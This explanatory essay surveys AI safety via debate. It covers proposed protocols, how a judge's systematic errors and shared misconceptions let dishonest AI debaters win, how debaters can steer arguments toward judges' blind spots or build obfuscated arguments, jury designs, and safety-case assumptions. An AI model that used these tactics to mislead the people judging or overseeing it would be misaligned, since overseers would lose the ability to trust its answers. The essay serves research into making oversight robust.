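Debate makes most of those judgments unnecessary. In a protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, one AI system, the proponent, writes out the whole computation, including a prediction of H's answer to every leaf question. A second system, the challenger, picks one entry it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that entry. If the final answer is wrong, at least one entry must also be wrong, so the challenger has an error to pick. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a fixed number of human answers is enough however long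 M is, and that an honest debater needs to do only slightly more work than M.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe M as a tree containing every possible argument and counterargument, with a judge's verdict on every path. A debate follows one path. They compare it to a game of Go, which covers only one sequence of moves but is still evidence of which player is better.

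To trust the result, developers need to know both that debate gives the same answer as M and that M's answer is true. The proofs establish only the first. If the judge, H, is wrong about a leaf question, a proponent who writes down the true answer will lose when the challenger picks that entry. Debate still reproduces M's answer, but that answer contains the judge's mistake.

Mistakes that vary from one occasion to the next do little harm, because M can ask H the same question several times and take the majority answer. If H answers correctly 70% of the time, and each answer is independent, the majority of 11 answers is right 92% of the time. But if a misconception lowers H's accuracy to 30%, the majority is right only 8% of the time. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect random errors to average out during training, and worry only about systematic ones.

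### Getting around a wrong belief in small steps

A judge who is wrong about a conclusion may still be right about every step toward it. Consider a judge who is 95% sure that switching doors in the Monty Hall puzzle wins half the time. The proponent claims that it wins two times in three. Instead of asking for a probability, the proponent describes 300 games in which the contestant always picks door 1, and asks three questions:

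1. In about how many games is the car behind door 1? (100.)
2. Does the car ever move when the host opens a door? (No.)
3. In the other 200 games, the host has to reveal the only other goat. Where is the car? (Behind the remaining closed door.)

M calculates that switching wins 200 of 300 games. Nobody asked the judge whether two closed doors are equally likely, so the judge's wrong belief about this never affected an answer.

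A consistent judge cannot accept all three steps and still give the conclusion a 5% chance. The conclusion can be false only if at least one step is false, so the judge's doubt about the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of their doubts about the steps. A judge who is 95% sure of each step has at most 15 percentage points of doubt about the conclusion, so must give it at least an 85% chance. To stay at 5%, the judge would need at least 95 points of doubt across the steps, an average of about 32 per step. The challenger would have to name a step that deserves that much doubt, giving the proponent a specific objection to answer.

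A judge can reject the conclusion of a long argument without contradicting themselves, even if they barely doubt any single step. Spread over 200 steps, 95 percentage points of doubt is less than half a point per step, so the judge can be over 99% sure of each one. Barnes and Christiano had a similar difficulty when they mapped out honest arguments about physics. They had written out less than half of each argument and already had about 30 statements. Where the debaters disagreed about a leaf, the gap was at most about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

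### When the wrong belief affects a step

The three questions avoid the misconception because the proponent chose them carefully. A proponent defending 1/2 would instead ask whether two doors are still closed, whether exactly one of them hides the car, and whether anything makes one likelier than the other. This judge would answer yes, yes and no, and M would reach 1/2. Breaking the problem down lets a proponent win with the true answer, but a proponent can still win with the false one.

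An honest challenger could reply by breaking the last question down further, into the 300 games. But the rules would have to allow this even though the judge feels able to answer directly, and give the more detailed answers priority. If the debate ends as soon as the judge feels ready to answer, the judge will answer based on the misconception.

An honest debater can lose because the judge is wrong about a single step. For example, a judge might accept three steps of a correct four-step argument 95% of the time each, but accept the fourth, which touches on the misconception, only 30% of the time. The judge's average accuracy on the steps is 79%, but the challenger chooses which step to dispute, so the honest proponent wins only 30% of the time. Developers who measure average accuracy on leaf questions could therefore greatly overestimate how often the honest side wins.

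Judges may also reject a step they had accepted once they see the conclusion it supports. A judge who has agreed to all three answers about the 300 games might see the total and decide that perhaps the host didn't have to reveal a goat. The theory leaves this out because it assumes H's answer depends only on the question, not on what the answer is used for. Developers could get closer to the theory by giving each leaf question to a different judge who doesn't know what the debate is about.

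However, a judge who sees only one step can't notice when a word changes meaning between steps. Buhl and colleagues list this as a way for M itself to go wrong. If a debater defines a term differently in different parts of an argument and people judge only the leaves, an invalid argument can pass. In the Monty Hall argument, "the host reveals a goat" could describe a host who knows where the car is or one who revealed a goat by luck. Cross-examination can expose such changes, but the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind does not include it. Hiding the conclusion from judges would therefore keep their prior from biasing them but make equivocation easier.

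### Allowing for errors in unknown places

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, the lead author of the 2018 debate proposal, suggested a way to allow for systematic errors. He assumes that H is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε (epsilon), and that nobody knows which ones. The fraction weights each question by how often it comes up, which Irving describes with a probability distribution, μ (mu). Known errors would be easier to handle. If developers knew that experts got a certain kind of yes-or-no question right only 30% of the time, they could avoid those questions or even reverse the answers.

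As before, a proponent defends a claim and a challenger attacks it. The challenger also chooses a set of questions that makes up at most ε of the distribution. Whenever the debate consults H about a question in that set, the challenger may replace H's answer with any other.

This power protects against false claims. If the proponent defends 1/2 by relying on the judge's belief that the two doors are equally likely, an honest challenger can put that question in the set and correct the answer. As long as H's mistakes fit within ε, the challenger can correct all of them, so a false claim can't win by relying on them.

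The harm is to true claims, which can lose because a dishonest challenger can replace right answers with wrong ones. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proponent can win if and only if some argument for the claim is robust to errors in an ε-fraction of answers.

A correct simple argument will often fail this test. Suppose the distribution covers a million equally common questions and ε is 1%, so the challenger can rewrite 10,000 answers. The argument about 300 games depends on three answers, and changing any one of them defeats it. The proponent would need more than 10,000 such arguments with no questions in common, or a single argument whose questions each made up more than 1% of the distribution.

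Irving's protocol would therefore stop an expert's misconception from helping a false claim win, but it would not help a mistaken expert accept a true claim. A three-sentence proof could even do worse than in an ordinary debate, because the challenger could overturn a step the judge had accepted.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised a similar objection in reply to Irving. Dai imagined replacing H with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will ever stop, and holding a debate about one program. The challenger could rewrite every answer relevant to that program, because they would be a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs. Dai noted that this works only if the challenger chooses which answers to rewrite after learning the question.

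In Irving's more detailed version, the challenger does learn the question first. Developers save a copy of the challenger at the start, because a list of all the questions in the set would be far too long to write down. At each leaf, they ask the copy whether to reject H's answer, resetting it each time to keep it consistent. To check that it doesn't reject too many answers, they test it on questions drawn from the distribution. If it rejected none of 300 answers, they could be about 95% confident that its rejection rate was below 1%. But a copy that rejected only the answers to the three questions that mattered in this debate would almost certainly pass. Irving also warned that the copy might have to work out a great deal in advance.

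Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε, since many of the questions have no correct answers available to compare with H's. Irving replied that teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would help if developers also knew the distribution. But a team of experts would repeat any mistake that its whole field makes. If experts were wrong on 3% of questions, and the whole field shared the mistake on 2%, comparing individuals with the team would suggest that ε was only about 1%.

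Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work and then lower it slightly, an option Irving admitted "isn't amazing." This sets ε to about the highest value that still allows useful work, but the judges' real error rate could be higher than that.

### How debaters can steer toward the errors

Irving also pointed out that the questions people normally answer may be very different from the leaf questions that trained debaters produce. Judges who rarely err on ordinary questions could therefore err often in debates.

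Suppose experts are right about 9,900 of 10,000 ordinary questions, an error rate of 1%. A dishonest debater gains most by ending the debate on one of the other 100. The judge's error rate then depends on how often the debater succeeds:

| Debates steered to a question the judge gets wrong | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 10% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 50.5% |
| All | 100% |

If a dishonest debater can always steer the debate to a question the judge gets wrong, a judge who is right about 99% of ordinary questions will be wrong in every debate. Honesty stops being the better strategy once the dishonest debater can do this in about half of debates.

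A misconception that rarely comes up in ordinary life can therefore still do a lot of damage if debaters can connect it to many topics. For example, the belief that two remaining possibilities must be equally likely could appear in arguments about genetics, insurance or software failures. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer arguments toward a judge's blind spots in this way. Kenton and colleagues have already seen debaters learn other ways to exploit a judge.

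Developers can at least see which leaf questions their trained debaters produce. They could have a more careful panel check a sample, then ban the questions that judges get wrong and retrain the debaters. But the debaters might then find other errors that judges make, and the panel would miss any mistake it shared with the judges. As Irving acknowledged, a limit on the error rate is still an assumption, whichever questions developers use.

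### Juries that share a mistake

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, a June 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. The paper argues that replacing the single judge with a diverse jury may reduce this risk.

The case for juries goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, as with the juries of three, a majority vote helps only if each juror is more likely than not to be right.

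Experts who are usually right can be on the wrong side of that line for particular questions. Suppose that on 90% of questions each expert is right 97% of the time, and that on the other 10% a shared misconception reduces this to 30%:

| Questions | One expert | Majority of 11 experts |
|---|---|---|
| No shared misconception (90%) | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Shared misconception (10%) | 30% | 8% |
| All | 90.3% | 90.8% |

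If the experts' errors were independent, a jury of 11 experts who were each right 90.3% of the time would be right 99.97% of the time. Adding jurors doesn't bring the jury's accuracy closer to that figure. With 101 experts, the jury would be right on 90.0% of questions, slightly worse than one expert. On the questions with a shared misconception, replacing a single expert with a jury of 11 also cuts an honest debater's chance of winning from 30% to 8%, which gives debaters a stronger reason to lie.

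Diversity helps if jurors have different misconceptions. Suppose each of three professions has its own blind spot, and its members are right 30% of the time on questions in that blind spot and 97% of the time on all others. On a question in one profession's blind spot, a jury of three of its members would reach the right verdict by majority vote only 22% of the time, while a jury with one member from each profession would reach it 96% of the time.

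This works only if the blind spots don't overlap, and debaters would have an incentive to look for questions where they overlap. Mixing professions might not help much with the Monty Hall puzzle, because so many people share the intuition that the answer is 1/2. Jurors from outside a field may also be unable to follow a technical argument. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, juries that began with a mistaken majority were still wrong more often than right after a debate.

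Discussion among judges could make a lack of diversity more harmful. When Carro and colleagues had panels of identical AI judges deliberate, minorities were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Much of the recent theory tries to solve a different problem, the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, picks a number X of suitable size, and states separately that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one statement is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which.

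Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct a less obvious version for every physics question they were studying. The debater repeatedly picks a relevant claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about one in a thousand. The argument then almost certainly contains an error, but even the debater doesn't know which claim is false.

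Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with this. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability, which it can do without finding the false claim. In the RSA example, the estimator could give each claim about an even chance of being true, which is too low to support the conclusion. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it has no better estimate to defend.

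Irving lists several requirements for this protocol, including that the prover can answer its own claims correctly and that the question is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. According to Buhl and colleagues, when a question is not stable, the protocol gives no answer instead of a false one.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with a similar advantage. The challenger needs to know which of the proponent's answers the conclusion depends on, but not which are wrong. The paper also proves which problems such debates can settle efficiently. The limit depends on fractional block sensitivity, which is roughly the number of separate groups of answers that could each overturn the conclusion. The argument about 300 games is easy to check by this measure because it has only three steps, but a wrong answer from the judge at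 any step would still defeat it.

Neither protocol corrects a wrong prior, because the honest debater in the Monty Hall debate already knows where the flaw is. Prover-estimator debate brings the result closer to M's, but if H is wrong about a leaf question that M depends on, M gives the wrong answer even when a judge considers every path. Stability doesn't help, because it only protects against small changes in probability, and a misconception can change a probability from 95% to 5%.

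*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that its limits apply only when the protocol treats human judgment as a black box. Complexity theorists obtained much stronger results for other kinds of proof once they let protocols use the black box's inner workings. For human judges, that might mean modeling how their beliefs distort their answers, which could show developers where the errors are. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* also recommends modeling systematic bias, and suggests having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before they choose a winner, as some courts and debating competitions do.

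### What a safety case assumes about its judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for a debate-trained AI system that does research inside an AI company. Their case is that the system has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well requires it to be mostly correct, that it will stay mostly correct in use, and that the company can tolerate its remaining errors. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines.

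The judge matters most to the claim that debaters must give correct answers to play well. Developers would have to show that people's systematic errors stay within some limit, and that an AI model trained to imitate those people doesn't add too many of its own. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people in trial debates. In mathematics, researchers could compare the verdicts with known answers, but success there might not carry over to other fields. In those fields, they could check whether verdicts look reasonable or show known biases, but this would miss unknown biases. Nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

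They restrict the system to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgments, partly because they expect people to be less biased on those questions. They also suggest letting debaters block types of claim that people tend to judge badly. In the Monty Hall debate, the honest side could block any appeal to the two doors looking alike. But a dishonest debater could try to block the steps of the proof, so someone would have to decide which requests to grant, and a judge who believes the answer is 1/2 would be a poor choice.

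As an extra safeguard, the company would use one of the system's research papers only if it passed several debates. This works well against random error. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate, and the debates are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of passing three. But if all the judges share a misconception, a false paper that relies on it could pass every time, and a correct paper that contradicts it could fail every time.

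Buhl and colleagues can't tell where judges will fail, so they assume that every error has the worst possible consequences and ask how many errors the company could survive. This approach is cautious, but it still requires a reliable upper limit on the number of errors.

### Research questions that stay hard when broken down

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, are less optimistic about relying on human judgment in AI research. They consider plans to have AI systems do much of the research on making their successors safe. This research includes many tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge in systematically wrong ways. They point out that whole scientific fields have held on to mistaken ideas, such as the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

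Breaking these tasks down may not remove the difficult judgments. For example, a judge trying to determine whether a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is. Experts may disagree about that as much as about the original question. Current protocols assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each small question. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking a task down is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often they are in safety research.

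Even correct answers to the small questions can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 that a new model is safe, and a reviewer starts out 50% confident that it is. If the evidence is independent, the combined ratio is 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the reviewer should be 99.998% confident. But if all ten papers depend on the same doubtful assumption, together they may provide little more evidence than one paper, and the reviewer should be only about 75% confident. A typical debate breaks a claim into steps that imply it, so it offers no good way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason.

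In many fields, experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that a company could deploy a dangerous AI system before that happens. They also expect training on human approval to concentrate a system's errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

One proposed way to test possible solutions is to use research projects that finished too recently for the AI systems to have learned the results. Researchers could ask experts who don't know the results to judge the steps of each project, then compare their answers with what later work established. This would estimate how often experts are wrong about small questions, at least where later work has settled the answer.
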